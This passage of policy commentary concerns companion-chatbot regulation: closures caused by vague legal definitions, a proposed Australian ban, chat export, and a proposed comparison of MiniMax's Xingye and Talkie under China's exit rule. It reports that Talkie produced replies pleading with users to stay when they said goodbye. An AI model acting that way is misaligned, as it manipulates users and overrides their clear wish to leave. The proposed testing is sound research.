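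The closures of July 2026 show that a vague definition can lead companies to remove even exempt tools. Australia's Senate could consider this before it votes on a ban on chatbots that seek "emotional intimacy". An American company, however, might keep a feature of doubtful legality and go to court. The closures also show that users need a proper way to export their chats, a lesson that applies in any country.

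China's exit rule also allows a comparison that no government has to organise. MiniMax has to follow the rule for Xingye but not for Talkie, which did badly in the farewell tests. Researchers could repeat those tests on the two apps, using both ordinary farewells and clear requests to leave. Differences in language and users would complicate the result, and there is no earlier figure for Xingye. But if Talkie still produced replies pleading with users to stay and Xingye did not, that would be early evidence that a legal ban on such replies can work.
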